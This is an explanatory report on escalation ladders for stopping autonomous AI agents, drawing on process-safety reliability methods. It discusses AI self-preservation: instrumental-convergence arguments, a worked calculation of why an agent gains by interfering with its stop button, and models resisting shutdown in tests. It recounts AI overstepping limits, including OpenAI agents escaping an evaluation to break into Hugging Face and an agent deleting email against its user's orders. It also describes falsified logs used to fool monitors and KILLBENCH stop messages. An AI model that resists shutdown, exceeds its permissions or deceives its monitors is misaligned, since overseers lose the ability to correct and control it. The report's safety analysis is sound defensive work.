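# Escalation ladders for stopping autonomous systems when software stops fail

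## What a ladder of stops is and why the first stop can fail

An escalation ladder is an ordered set of ways to stop a machine or an AI system, each for use when the earlier ones fail or come too late. Process engineers have long protected refineries and chemical plants with layers like these. The idea is newer for AI, and it became more urgent in 2026 as developers connected their models to programs that run code, use accounts and move money. Such a model is called an AI agent, and its errors can be actions as well as text. In July 2026, members of Congress from both parties introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of advanced AI to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut down their products.

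The phrase "kill switch" suggests a single button. Mark Nitzberg of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley says that a factory can have one big switch that shuts off every machine, but that for AI this is "a little bit more of an aspiration than a reality" (Hall, *What even is an AI kill switch?*, *Scientific American*, September 2026).

Here, a stop is any action that halts a running system or ends its effects on the world. Cancelling a password or pulling out a cable can be a stop. Each stop in a ladder is a rung with its own trigger, operator and way of acting.

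*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies interrupt dangerous machines, treats the subway escalator as the simplest case because the hazard is visible and anyone present may press the button. An escalator can stop in two ways. A glide stop, for ordinary purposes, slows the steps gradually so that riders keep their footing. An emergency stop takes effect at once and can throw them. Both leave the escalator stationary, which is its safe state, a condition in which people can leave the system without its causing further harm. Other machines are harder to bring to a safe state. A refinery holds material hot and under pressure, and a sudden cut of power can release it, so operators have to shut the plant down in a fixed order.

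Even a working stop button on an escalator can fail if nobody presses it. In February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the foot of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, with a marked button beside them, before a transit employee stopped the machine. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders of the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped a second person in July, it was stopped within about two minutes. Two incidents are too few to show that the campaign made the difference. The opposite error is stopping when there is no danger, which engineers call a spurious trip. Washington's transit authority once chose not to publicize its escalator buttons because it feared that pranksters would injure riders with them, and it put up prominent signs only after an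 escalator strangled someone.

### Stops that wait for a command

The Davis escalator ran as long as nobody acted. A fail-open system is designed to keep running unless a stop command arrives and works, while a fail-closed system stops when it loses power, signal or permission. Perez describes a common arrangement in process plants in which losing power or signal drives the process toward its safe state. Cutting the wire to a fail-closed machine stops it, but a fail-open machine keeps running and can no longer receive the stop command.

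A dead-man's control fails closed because the system runs only while a person or device keeps renewing its permission, as a lawnmower runs only while the user holds down the bar on the handle. Nitzberg suggested to Hall a similar control for data center chips, which would let the system operate only if a message came in from the authorities every minute. Such a control can stop a system without anyone having to notice the danger, agree about it and get a command through. But each lost message causes an unneeded stop, anyone who can block the messages can halt the system, and anyone who can forge them can keep it running.

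Most stops for AI still wait for a command, but a procedure can make stopping the default without changing the hardware. In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested broke out of their enclosure and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), OpenAI has since set up an AI monitor that alerts staff to dangerous behavior, and the staff must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. A person still has to act, though, and software can do a lot in half an hour. OpenAI says it is aiming for fully autonomous shutdown in severe cases.

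### The six-rung ladder

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper by Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (October 2026), gives the fullest ladder for AI so far. It addresses loss of control, in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous AI system. Its ladder runs from the most precise and cheapest response to the least precise and costliest. The second rung involves credentials, the passwords, keys and tokens that let an agent use accounts and services.

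| Rung | Action | Who acts | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detection and monitoring | Developer, or the firm deploying the system | The system conceals its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2 | Voluntary network disconnection; revoking credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The agent holds credentials or accounts that no human knows about |
| 3 | Shutting down the model | Developer | Copies already run on machines the developer does not control |
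| 4 | Shutting down the facility | Data center operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5 | Compelled network disconnection | Companies that carry internet traffic, exchanges where networks meet, landlords of shared data centers | Responders must reach many private parties, a single missed path is a problem, and the legal powers are ill-suited or untested |
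| 6 | Disconnection from the electrical grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the facility running, or the agent uses computers outside US jurisdiction |

The first rung, detection, provides the reason to use the other five but does not itself stop the system. If detection fails, all five may go unused, whereas rung 4 is still available if rung 3 fails.

Colgan and colleagues illustrate the ladder with an invented but ordinary-looking case. A mid-sized firm licenses a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time), adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it on leased machines. The license gives the developer no operational control over the adapted agent, so rung 3 is missing from the start. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including hospitals and utilities, and creates new credentials under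 the firm's own billing account. No complete list of its access exists, so rung 2 fails. Rung 1 shows nothing because the agent feeds the firm falsified logs throughout this period.

Colgan and colleagues attribute failures before the last rung to four conditions: a developer unwilling to act, a developer unable to act, a system that has used its own credentials and monitoring against its operators, and people who cannot agree quickly enough that anyone has lost control. An AI system that deceives or persuades the people in charge could produce all four, whereas in a chemical plant one might hope they would rarely coincide. Colgan and colleagues argue that an adversarial system would try to produce them. They also concede that cutting the power is unlikely to work if an agent can re-establish itself on other computers faster than people can detect it and issue an order.

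### Why responders may skip rungs

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), sorts stops by three properties that give responders reasons not to start at the top of a numbered list and work down. The intervention level is the technical layer at which the stop acts, from chips and buildings up to software and communications. The intervention owner is whoever has technical control of the stop, often someone other than the developer. The intervention action is what the owner does, and it can be narrow or broad. At the network level, an owner might block one address or sever the connections among many. At the infrastructure level, an owner might disconnect anything from one chip to an entire data center.

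A stop's level on the ladder does not determine how many people it disrupts. Physically switching off a single chip may affect fewer people than withdrawing a popular model, which is done entirely in software. The right stop also depends on the incident. For a criminal misusing a commercial model, Feldgoise and colleagues list address filtering, access restrictions and disconnecting chips as possible responses. An agent that has escaped without its deployer's knowledge may require several broader stops together, which take more coordination. They advise finding where the incident originates and then choosing the least disruptive stop, or combination of stops, that will halt it. Time spent on rung 3 is wasted if copies are already running elsewhere.

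Two events in 2026 show this. In the Hugging Face intrusion, Perez recounts, the victim's defenders made the first effective stop, without knowing where the attack came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. The second event shows that a targeted stop is possible only if someone has built the means for it beforehand. In June, the US government directed Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

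### How a software stop fails

Sometimes the first stop fails simply because the program has crashed or ignores the command. Many stop commands are requests that the running program must carry out itself, which a frozen program cannot do. Operating systems therefore also offer a forced kill, which ends a program without relying on it to respond. AI agents have a similar division. Perez points out that a model only produces output, and that conventional software turns the output into an email or a payment. An instruction to stop is just more text for the model to process, but closing the account that the software uses works whatever the model writes.

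A stop command can also work but come too late, halting the system without ending its effects. In one of Perez's scenarios, an agent sells off an investment portfolio faster than the owner can read the confirmations. Halting the agent afterward does not bring back the shares, and reversing the trades is slow, costly and incomplete. In another, a misaligned agent diverts electricity from the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. Someone stops the agent, but the plants take days to recover.

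A model is also harder to stop if it has been copied. Its weights are a file of learned numbers, and anyone with that file and enough chips can run the model. Colgan and colleagues note that running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so more places could host a copy than could have trained the model, and those places are smaller and less visible. Even one deployment may have no single plug to pull because, as Axios observes, strong AI systems run across multiple computers.

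Often nobody gives the order to stop. The riders at Davis station had the means and the right to act but did not. In another of Perez's scenarios, an agent lets a connected oven overheat, and the only person in the kitchen is a child with no account on the system. In another, an assistant gradually exceeds its assigned task through small, reasonable steps, none of which would justify intervention on its own. Training and clear rules do not guarantee a decision either. Airline pilots are supposed to abandon a landing when the approach is unstable, but a Flight Safety Foundation report cited by Perez found that they did so in only about 3% of such approaches.

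The remaining possibility has no counterpart in an escalator or a refinery: the system may act against the stop.

### Why a system might resist its own shutdown

A machine can have a reason to avoid being turned off without fearing death. Omohundro (2008) argued in *The basic AI drives* that intelligent systems with harmless goals could still behave harmfully unless people designed them with care, and he listed self-protection among the tendencies to expect. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) gives the example of a machine whose goal is to play good chess. It can't play chess when it is off, so it has a reason to keep itself from being turned off. The same reasoning applies to almost any other goal, because continuing to run would help the machine achieve it. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence, meaning that agents with different final goals have reason to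 pursue some of the same means.

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) set three requirements for an agent: it shuts down when someone presses a button, it does not try to prevent or cause the press, and it otherwise pursues its goals competently. He then proved that agents meeting some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to prevent or cause the press, even when they must sacrifice something to do so.

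A simplified calculation shows why an agent may interfere with its stop button. Suppose someone will press the button with probability *g* if the agent leaves it alone, and the agent can lower this probability to *f* by interfering. Let *U* be the value the agent expects if the button stays unpressed and *P* the value it expects if someone presses it. Leaving the button alone is worth (1 − *g*)*U* + *gP*, and interfering is worth (1 − *f*)*U* + *fP*. Interfering is therefore worth (*g* − *f*)(*U* − *P*) more, which is positive whenever the agent expects to do better by staying on. If interfering cuts the chance of a press from 50% to 10%, and the agent values running at 10 and being off at 0, it gains 4 units. It would still interfere if doing so used up anything less than those 4 units. If the agent expects to do better switched off, it has a reason to get the button pressed. It has no reason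 to influence the button either way only if it values the two outcomes equally.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) thinks Thornley's theorem establishes less than its users suppose, at least as a premise in arguments for human extinction. An agent may have many goals at once, including respect for human wishes, and a gain for one goal need not outweigh a loss to another. His more interesting objection is that a request to shut down changes the situation. Thorstad's dog, for example, would rather eat what it has found but drops it when told to. Similarly, an urgent human request is evidence that carrying on may end badly, and an agent that cares about the outcome should lower its estimate of *U*. Thornley's theorem also assumes that the agent is indifferent to tampering with the button as such, which would not be true of an agent that cares about obeying people.

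*The Veto Variable* (2026) defends the older argument against another critic, who holds that it depends on which goals one assumes to be likely. The paper replies that early shutdown necessarily hinders any goal that requires a period of continued operation. That seems right, but it establishes only that an agent with such a goal has some incentive to avoid shutdown. It doesn't answer Thorstad's question of whether that incentive outweighs everything else the agent cares about.

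The dispute matters less to someone designing a ladder, because Thorstad's replies assume an agent that gives weight to human wishes, and the system that most needs stopping may give them too little weight or none. Some models have already resisted shutdown in contrived tests. This is reason enough to want stops that do not depend on the agent's consent. Perez reaches a similar conclusion, that a stop should rest on controls the agent cannot alter, disable or circumvent.

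### When too much depends on the system

A working stop switch may go unused because too many people rely on the system it would shut off. Governments face this problem with banks they consider too big to fail. They can legally close such a bank, but doing so would hurt its depositors and borrowers, who will lobby against the closure. An AI system that handles a hospital's scheduling or a company's payments gains defenders in the same way, even if it does nothing to seek them. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, warns that a shutdown could disrupt daily operations around the world and urges organizations to plan for one. The developer also has its own reasons to hesitate. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, told Hall that a local cutoff is probably "technically trivial", but that the incentives don't favor using it because a shutdown carries competitive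 and operational costs.

So far this argument rests more on incentives than on measured effects. Anthropic's withdrawal of its models from every user in June 2026 is weak counterevidence, because the company had released the public version only three days earlier and few customers can have built much on it by then. The same order would have been much harder to obey after three years of use, even though the switch was the same.

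## How much protection extra layers give

A second rung is useful to the extent that it works when the first one fails. Engineers start from each rung's probability of failure on demand, the chance that it won't work when needed in an emergency. If two rungs each fail one time in ten, and for unrelated reasons, both fail one time in a hundred. A third such rung makes it one in a thousand. Multiplying the probabilities this way is valid only under conditions that real ladders often don't meet.

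### Multiplying the layers

Chemical engineers do this calculation in a layer of protection analysis, a method that the US Center for Chemical Process Safety devised. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026) gives the example of a tank whose outlet valve closes unexpectedly about once a year, so that pressure builds up. An electronic shutdown that fails one time in 100 and a mechanical relief valve that fails one time in 10 together reduce the expected rate of dangerous overpressure to once in 1,000 years. In a full analysis, engineers repeat the multiplication for every event that could start the accident, add the results and compare the total with the rate the company will tolerate. In Lundteigen's worked table, the total is one accident in 833 years and the tolerable rate is one in 10,000 years. Adding a shutdown function that fails one time in 20 reduces the total to one in about 16,700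 years.

Analysts never assume that the plant's ordinary control system fails less than one time in ten, and they give it no credit as a layer of protection if the trouble began in the control system itself. The same rule makes sense for AI. In a loss of control, the trouble begins in the model, so the model's trained willingness to shut down on request should not be counted as a layer of protection.

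Two standards from the International Electrotechnical Commission govern the electronic layers. Manufacturers of safety equipment mostly use IEC 61508, and the process plants that install the equipment use IEC 61511. Both sort safety functions into four safety integrity levels:

| Safety integrity level | Probability of failure on demand | Factor by which it reduces accidents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |
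| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

These bands are for functions that a plant needs less than once a year. For functions needed more often, the standards limit dangerous failures per hour instead. Some industries exclude level 4 as unrealistic, though many railway signaling functions meet it. A higher level also has stricter requirements for hardware, software and procedures, because the probability calculation leaves out some kinds of failure.

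### Failures that stay hidden until a test

A shutdown valve may stand open for a year without moving. If it rusts in place, nobody finds out until a test or an emergency. Lundteigen (2026), in *Reliability and Safety Analysis*, derives the standard formulas from this problem. Suppose hidden dangerous failures occur at a constant rate λ, and engineers test the valve at intervals of length *T* and repair whatever they find. The probability that the valve has failed is zero right after a test and rises steadily to about λ*T* just before the next one, provided that λ*T* is small. An emergency can come at any time between tests, so the average probability of failure on demand is about λ*T*/2, and testing twice as often halves it.

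With a second, identical valve, either one can stop the flow. Engineers call each valve a channel. The chance that both have failed by time *t* is about (λ*t*)², and the average of that over the interval is (λ*T*)²/3. *Simplified formulae for complex architectures* (Groot, 2025) also shows that this is a third more than the square of λ*T*/2. The average is higher because engineers test both valves on the same day, so both are most likely to be broken in the weeks before the next test. Testing them half an interval apart would lower the average to about (λ*T*)² × 5/24.

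The formula still assumes that the valves break for unrelated reasons. In a common-cause failure, one event disables several channels at once. Lundteigen's examples include two valves that cannot close because both have the same undersized actuator, and two pressure sensors that misread because technicians calibrated both with the same faulty procedure. The usual model assigns a fraction β of each channel's failures to causes that disable the other channel too. These behave like the failures of a single channel and add βλ*T*/2, while the independent part shrinks slightly:

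average probability of failure ≈ ((1 − β)λ*T*)²/3 + βλ*T*/2

If λ*T* = 0.02 and β = 5%, one channel alone fails about one time in 100. Two independent channels would fail together with probability 0.00013. Common causes add 0.0005, which brings the total to about 0.0006. They therefore account for roughly four-fifths of the risk, even though they cause only one in twenty of each channel's failures. A third identical channel would make the chance of all channels failing independently negligible, but common causes would keep the total at about 0.0005.

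The result depends heavily on β, and engineers have often guessed it too low. Lundteigen gives 1% to 10% as typical. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations and proposed values of 11% to 20%, depending on the equipment. The industry's 2013 handbook had used 5% to 7%. The new averages are also uncertain, because the installations differed widely and some had no common-cause failures in certain equipment. For shutdown valves, Hauge and colleagues raised β from 5% to 12%. At 12%, the pair of channels above fails with probability 0.0013 instead of 0.0006, which moves the same hardware from the level 3 band to the level 2 band.

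### One event that disables several rungs

The same effect is larger in a ladder whose rungs are individually unreliable. Suppose three rungs each fail in one emergency out of ten. If they fail independently, all three fail together with probability 0.001. But if half of each rung's failures come from a single shared event, which disables all three in one emergency out of twenty, that probability rises to about 0.05. This is fifty times as high as with independent failures, and it means the two extra rungs only halve the risk of relying on one.

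Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, point out that ten AI safety techniques that each fail one time in ten would all fail together once in ten billion times if they were independent, and once in ten times if they were perfectly correlated. They compared seven techniques for making AI systems behave as intended with seven conditions that might defeat them. The techniques that are easy to add to current training, such as learning from human or AI feedback, shared almost all their weaknesses. Dung and Mai call the analysis exploratory, and it covers training methods, not stops. But their practical advice also applies to stops. A technique that fails more often can be the better addition if it fails for different reasons.

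If the three-rung ladder gains a fourth rung that the shared event also disables, the chance of total failure stays at about 0.05, even if that rung otherwise fails only one time in 100. If the fourth rung is instead one that the event cannot disable, the chance drops to about 0.015, even if that rung fails three times in ten. A chemical plant gets the same benefit from pairing an electronic shutdown with a mechanical relief valve. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) recommends separating AI safeguards by mechanism, by the model they use and by the organization that runs them.

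Layer of protection analysis deals with the problem by giving credit only to independent layers. *Dependent, independent, and pseudo-independent protection layers in risk analysis* describes this as too pessimistic, because partly dependent layers still reduce the risk somewhat, though treating them as independent would be too optimistic. Analysts have also often been confused about which layers qualify as independent, as AIChE's *Is It Really an Independent Protection Layer?* reports from more than fifteen years of practice. Refineries, reactors and oil wells have all had accidents in which supposedly separate layers failed together.

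There is some evidence that layers of control fail together in AI agents too. *The CASE Framework* (2026) classifies publicly known incidents by the layers of control that failed. Among the incidents that better controls on a single agent could have interrupted, 68% also involved a failure of supervision and 83% a failure in engineering or operations. These percentages can't be used as values of β. A problem that a second layer catches may never become a public incident, so the record probably overstates how often layers fail together.

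### Why an adversary breaks the arithmetic

The formulas treat failures as accidents and assume that emergencies occur independently of the state of the safety equipment. Neither assumption is reliable if the autonomous system is resisting the stop, because, as Colgan and colleagues argue, it would try to cause several failures at once.

Even a single check can have very different failure rates in the two situations. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) cites tests of whether leading language models notice requests that fall outside their permitted domain. The models missed about 12% of plainly worded requests and about 71% of requests reworded to deceive them. At those rates, three independent checks would all miss a plainly worded request about once in 500 attempts and a deceptively worded one about once in three. This calculation may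 understate the failure rate, because it assumes the checks fail independently, and wording that deceives one language model may well deceive another.

Protection also depends on when the stop is needed. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, consider a pair of channels that engineers test once a year and take out of service together for a month whenever one needs repair. Hidden failures make the pair unavailable about 0.003% of the time, and repairs about 0.15%, nearly sixty times as much. That 0.15% is tolerable for accidents that happen at random, but an agent that could read the maintenance calendar could wait for the repair month, when the stop is certain to fail.

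A more useful measure against an adversary may be the minimal cut set, the smallest combination of failures that defeats the whole system. Suppose that credential revocation, model shutdown and the alert to the data center all depend on one administrator's account. Whoever takes over that account defeats all three rungs, so the cut set has one member, however well each rung performs in tests. Colgan and colleagues mention two real candidates for such a shared weakness: the computer systems that would carry a shutdown order, and the monitoring people use to recognize that an order is needed. A manual breaker that no network can reach would add a member to the cut set, because the agent would also have to deceive or persuade the person at the breaker. But if that person relies on the same falsified monitoring as everyone else, the agent has already deceived them.

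The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) lists seven core attributes of an independent protection layer, including independence, reliability, access security and control over later changes. In a chemical plant, access security mostly keeps employees from altering settings they should leave alone. For AI, it also has to keep out the system that the layer is meant to stop.

### Which rungs finish in time

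A rung also fails if it works too late. Sakharov (2026) notes in *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* that even an independent barrier at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, whose beams and magnets hold enough energy to wreck the machine, gives no protection if it acts after the damage. The time a stop takes should be counted from the start of the misbehavior and include detection, decision, action and a check that the system has stopped. Without the check, responders cannot know whether they need the next rung.

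Suppose serious harm follows 60 minutes after an AI agent begins to misbehave, and the four available rungs need 5, 30, 40 and 600 minutes from start to finish. The number that can help depends on when responders start them:

| Time the rung needs | Finishes at, one after another | Finishes at, all started together | Finishes at, others started after the 5-minute rung fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 5 | 5 | 5 |
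| 30 minutes | 35 | 30 | 35 |
| 40 minutes | 75 | 40 | 45 |
| 600 minutes | 675 | 600 | 605 |
| **Rungs that finish within 60 minutes** | 2 | 3 | 3 |

If responders try the rungs one at a time, they reach the 40-minute rung too late, though it would have worked if started by minute 20. Starting every rung at once leaves time for it but causes more disruption. If the 5-minute rung works nine times out of ten, then nine times out of ten the responders start the slower, more disruptive rungs unnecessarily. The plan in the last column is better for these numbers. Responders wait five minutes and start the other rungs together only if the quick stop fails. They still have time for three rungs before the deadline, and the heavier disruption occurs in one emergency out of ten.

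Rungs that start together can also interfere with each other. For instance, disconnecting a data center from the network might block a remote shutdown command or prevent the developer from checking whether it worked.

Suppose each rung fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, going from two timely rungs to three cuts the chance of failure from 0.01 to 0.001. With the shared event that disables every rung in one emergency out of twenty, the same step cuts it only from about 0.053 to 0.050. Accepting a lot of extra disruption for that gain makes little sense, and removing the shared event would be a better use of the effort.

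A late start delays every rung by the same amount. If the first warning comes 40 minutes late, only the 5-minute rung can finish in time, whatever order the responders choose. The half hour that OpenAI's staff have to identify a false alarm would use up half of this one-hour budget. The 600-minute rung would have to begin nine hours before the agent misbehaved, so it is useful only against slower harms, unless people can do most of the work in advance. Agreeing beforehand who gives the order, and who at the data center receives it, would save some of those minutes.

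### Missed stops and unneeded stops

Making a stop more sensitive reduces missed stops and increases unneeded ones. Engineers adjust the balance by choosing how many detectors must agree. The figures below use the earlier formulas with λ*T* = 0.02 and assume that each detector gives a false alarm on one day in a hundred. They leave out common causes.

| Detectors needed to trigger the stop | Chance of missing a real emergency | Chance of an unneeded stop on a given day |
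|---|---|---|
| The only one | 0.01 | 1% |
| Either of two | 0.00013 | 2% |
| Both of two | 0.02 | 0.01% |
| Any two of three | 0.0004 | 0.03% |

Requiring two out of three detectors to agree improves on a single detector in both respects, but the advantage depends on the detectors being different. In an example by Lundteigen and Rausand with three identical channels, two of which must work, and a β of 10%, common causes produce about 87% of the system's failures. Three copies of the same AI monitor might do worse, since a trick that works on one would probably work on all three, and a harmless but odd-looking task could set off all three.

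In the simplest case, stopping is worthwhile when the probability of serious harm, multiplied by the cost of that harm, exceeds the cost of stopping. If the harm would cost $200 million and suspending one agent costs $1 million, responders should act at any probability above 0.5%. Shutting down the whole data center for $50 million would require a probability above 25%. If a stop works only half the time, its threshold doubles. More expensive rungs therefore require stronger evidence, but gathering it uses up the time in which those rungs could still help. Cheap, reversible stops are valuable partly because responders can use them while still unsure.

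Unneeded stops can be dangerous, although Lundteigen writes that safety analyses usually give them little attention because the losses are mainly economic. Unexpectedly stopping and restarting a large plant can create new hazards, and the same may be true of an AI system that a hospital depends on. Some unneeded stops, however, reveal faults early. A broken wire stops a fail-closed machine at once, but in a fail-open one it can go unnoticed until an emergency.

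A rung that nobody tests becomes less reliable over time. The single channel with a yearly λ*T* of 0.02 fails about one time in 100 when it is tested annually. If nobody tests it for ten years, its average chance of failure over the decade rises to about one in 11, and the chance that it has failed by the end is about 18%. People change account permissions, move models to new machines and leave their jobs, and any of these can disable a software stop without anyone noticing.

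One successful test is weak evidence that a rung is reliable. Showing with 95% confidence that it fails at most one time in ten takes 29 successful trials in a row, and showing that it fails at most one time in a thousand takes about 3,000. A developer could revoke an agent's credentials that many times in an automated test, but cutting the power to a working data center 3,000 times is impractical.

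The test also has to resemble the emergency. Lundteigen gives the example of a working smoke detector that never detects smoke because someone installed it in the wrong place. In 2008, an electrical fault at the Large Hadron Collider released several tonnes of helium into the tunnel, at a rate well above the worst case an earlier risk analysis had considered credible. For an AI system, a drill in which the agent cooperates and the staff expect the alarm tests the switch, but not the detection of a problem or the decision to use the switch.

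## Stopping an AI agent through software and credentials

Software stops are the fastest steps on an AI escalation ladder and take the least effort. They work by breaking the chain of programs that turns a model's text into action.

### From the model's output to an outside service

Suppose a company asks an agent to pay its invoices. A program called a harness sends the model the company's instructions and a list of tools it may use. The model returns text, some of it in a format that the harness recognizes as a request to use a tool, for example to pay $400 to a named supplier. The harness checks whether its settings allow the request, attaches a credential for the company's bank account and sends the request to the bank. The bank's computers check the credential and move the money without receiving the model's reasoning. The harness then adds the bank's reply to the text and sends everything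 back to the model, which produces the next request. An agent can repeat this loop thousands of times without anyone reading what it writes.

People can break the loop in several places:

| What they halt | Who can do it | What it prevents | What may continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| One request | Whoever runs the harness | A single action | The agent, which can try another way |
| A session (one run of the loop) | Whoever runs the harness | Further steps in that task | Programs the agent has started, and other sessions |
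| A process or a whole virtual machine | Whoever runs the computer | Everything running inside it | Work the agent has handed to other machines |
| A credential or account | The outside service, or whoever issued the credential | Further actions through that account | Actions through other accounts |
| The model service | The developer or a cloud provider | Every agent that relies on that service | Programs that no longer need the model, and copies of the model elsewhere |

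A running program, or process, can start other processes that keep running after it ends. If the invoice agent has launched a separate program to download bank statements, ending the agent's session may not stop the download. Developers often confine an agent to a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer, and shutting down that machine stops every process inside it.

How quickly a revoked credential stops working depends on how the outside service checks it. Some services look up each credential in a central list, so deleting it from the list blocks the next request. Others accept a signed token, a digital pass whose signature and expiry time the service can check itself. Unless the service also checks a list of cancelled tokens, a token with an hour left will work for another hour. Short expiry times can make credentials act as a dead-man's control. If an agent needs a new token every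 five minutes, responders can stop it by refusing to issue the next one, and it also stops if the system that issues tokens breaks down.

Some companies already sell software stops that vary in scope. According to Axios, Agent Kill Switch, a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft, lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company's account, and then blocks the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft says the stop holds even if the agent tries to evade it, but that can only be true of credentials the product controls.

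The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) has a companion report on AI agents that lists interruptibility among ten principles for managing their risks. Two others, least privilege and traceable identity, make a graduated response possible. Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task requires, so that responders have fewer accounts to close. Traceable identity lets them tell which agent is using which account. Without it, they may have to stop all the agents when they only need to stop one.

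Many harmful AI systems run with no effective stop. Perez had two language models classify about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm, and among the 1,213 he kept, roughly 80% involved no stop. Where someone could have stopped the system but nobody did, the missing element was mostly technical capacity for agents and mostly legal or institutional for informational and economic harms.

### Why an order to the agent is a weak stop

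In February 2026, an AI agent deleted email in bulk from the inbox of its user, Summer Yue, although she had told it not to act without her approval. Yue's job at Meta is to make sure AI agents behave as intended. *Rogue AI is already here* (Krueger, 2026) recounts that the agent kept going despite her repeated orders to stop, until she shut it off by other means. Yue wrote online that she could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. She thought the agent had condensed its earlier text to save space because her inbox was large, and that her instruction to wait for approval had been lost in the process.

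An order typed to an agent is only more text for the model. It may not arrive until the current action finishes, and the harness may shorten or drop it as the text grows. Even when the model receives the order, it may give more weight to other text, including the original task. Ending the process avoids all of these problems.

This advantage disappears if the agent controls the program that is supposed to stop it. An agent with administrator rights on its own machine could change the harness's settings or restart a process that someone had ended. The stop must therefore run from a machine and an account that the agent cannot alter.

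In tests, some models have interfered with their own shutdown, though less often in ordinary scenarios than in those designed to provoke it. Even a low rate is a problem for a company that runs many agents. If each of a thousand agents independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of interfering, the chance that at least one would interfere would be about 63%.

The owner of a website that a malicious agent is visiting may have no access to the agent's harness and cannot end its process, but can put a message on the page telling it to stop. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2026) introduces KILLBENCH, a benchmark that measures how well such messages work. The paper calls this method an external kill switch because it needs no access to the agent's internals, but the method still depends on how the model responds to the message.

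KILLBENCH contains 550 harmful requests in eight scenarios, including harassment, cybercrime and the collection of personal data. It also has 250 harmless tasks, to show whether a stop message also stops legitimate agents. Lee and colleagues tested four kinds of message, from a plain legal warning to text selected by a learning algorithm. They tried them on ordinary text-based agents, agents that also process images, agents told beforehand to ignore stop messages, and an agent built on a model with its safety training removed.

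A malicious agent sometimes refuses the task before it sees the message, so Lee and colleagues exclude those runs from their main measure. Suppose that in 100 runs the agent refuses on its own 60 times, stops as soon as it reads the message 30 times, and continues despite the message 10 times. Their main measure would be 75%, because the message stopped the agent in 30 of the 40 runs in which the agent saw it. Counting all 100 runs would give 30%.

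They found that whether an agent stopped was a matter of chance, and that the odds depended strongly on the underlying model. All four messages also stopped harmless agents. The conditions favored the messages, since the researchers placed each one on the second page the agent visited and made sure the agent read it. On a real website, an agent might never open the right page, or its harness might cut the message out. In the example above, if only half the agents saw the message, the 75% would fall to about 38%. A website owner with nothing better might still use such a message, but an operator who can end the process or revoke the account has no reason to rely on one.

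### What continues after the agent stops

Other systems can keep carrying out an agent's instructions after an operator shuts it down. Suppose the invoice agent has set up a job that emails customers with unpaid invoices every night. The job is an ordinary program that no longer needs the model, so it will keep sending emails after the shutdown. A payment waiting in the bank's queue will also go through unless someone cancels it. If the agent has asked another agent to chase a debt, the second agent may carry on because it hasn't been notified that the first has stopped.

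Revoking the credentials that the company issued may also fail to stop the agent, because it may have found others in a document or created a new account. If it has the secret key that a service uses to sign its tokens, it can make new credentials as fast as responders revoke the old ones, so they have to replace the key. To find any remaining credentials and accounts, responders need records of what the agent did, preferably ones that it could not edit. Deleting the agent's machine too soon could destroy those records.

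Someone who stops an agent cannot recall data it has already published, or shut down a copy of the model on a machine nobody knows about. A full software stop therefore requires ending the agent's activity, finding its jobs, messages, credentials and copies, and checking that none of them has restarted it.

### The July 2026 incident

A break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents tested several of these stops. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, with some safeguards turned off. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes the agents' actions and the attempts to stop them.

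| Date in 2026 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal OpenAI team notices unauthorized messages between agents and unauthorized internet access |
| June 27 | A security alert leads staff to a running evaluation; they advise that there is no need to stop it |
| July 5 | After an outage, responders take a compromised internal server offline and revoke the agents' credentials |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes the evaluations |
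| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face, which detects and stops the intrusion |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing which model was behind it |
| July 19, 12:03 | OpenAI's security monitoring raises an alert |
| July 19, 17:37 | OpenAI starts stopping the evaluation runs |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion |
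| July 23 | OpenAI reports that it has shut down all work using the main model's family |
| July 29 | OpenAI shuts down another version of the model that it had missed |

Hugging Face estimated that OpenAI's agents spent roughly two and a half days inside its systems, in a passage that skybrian quotes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. The agents were active outside their test environment for much longer. OpenAI began stopping the runs nearly twelve days after the agents returned to the internet on July 8.

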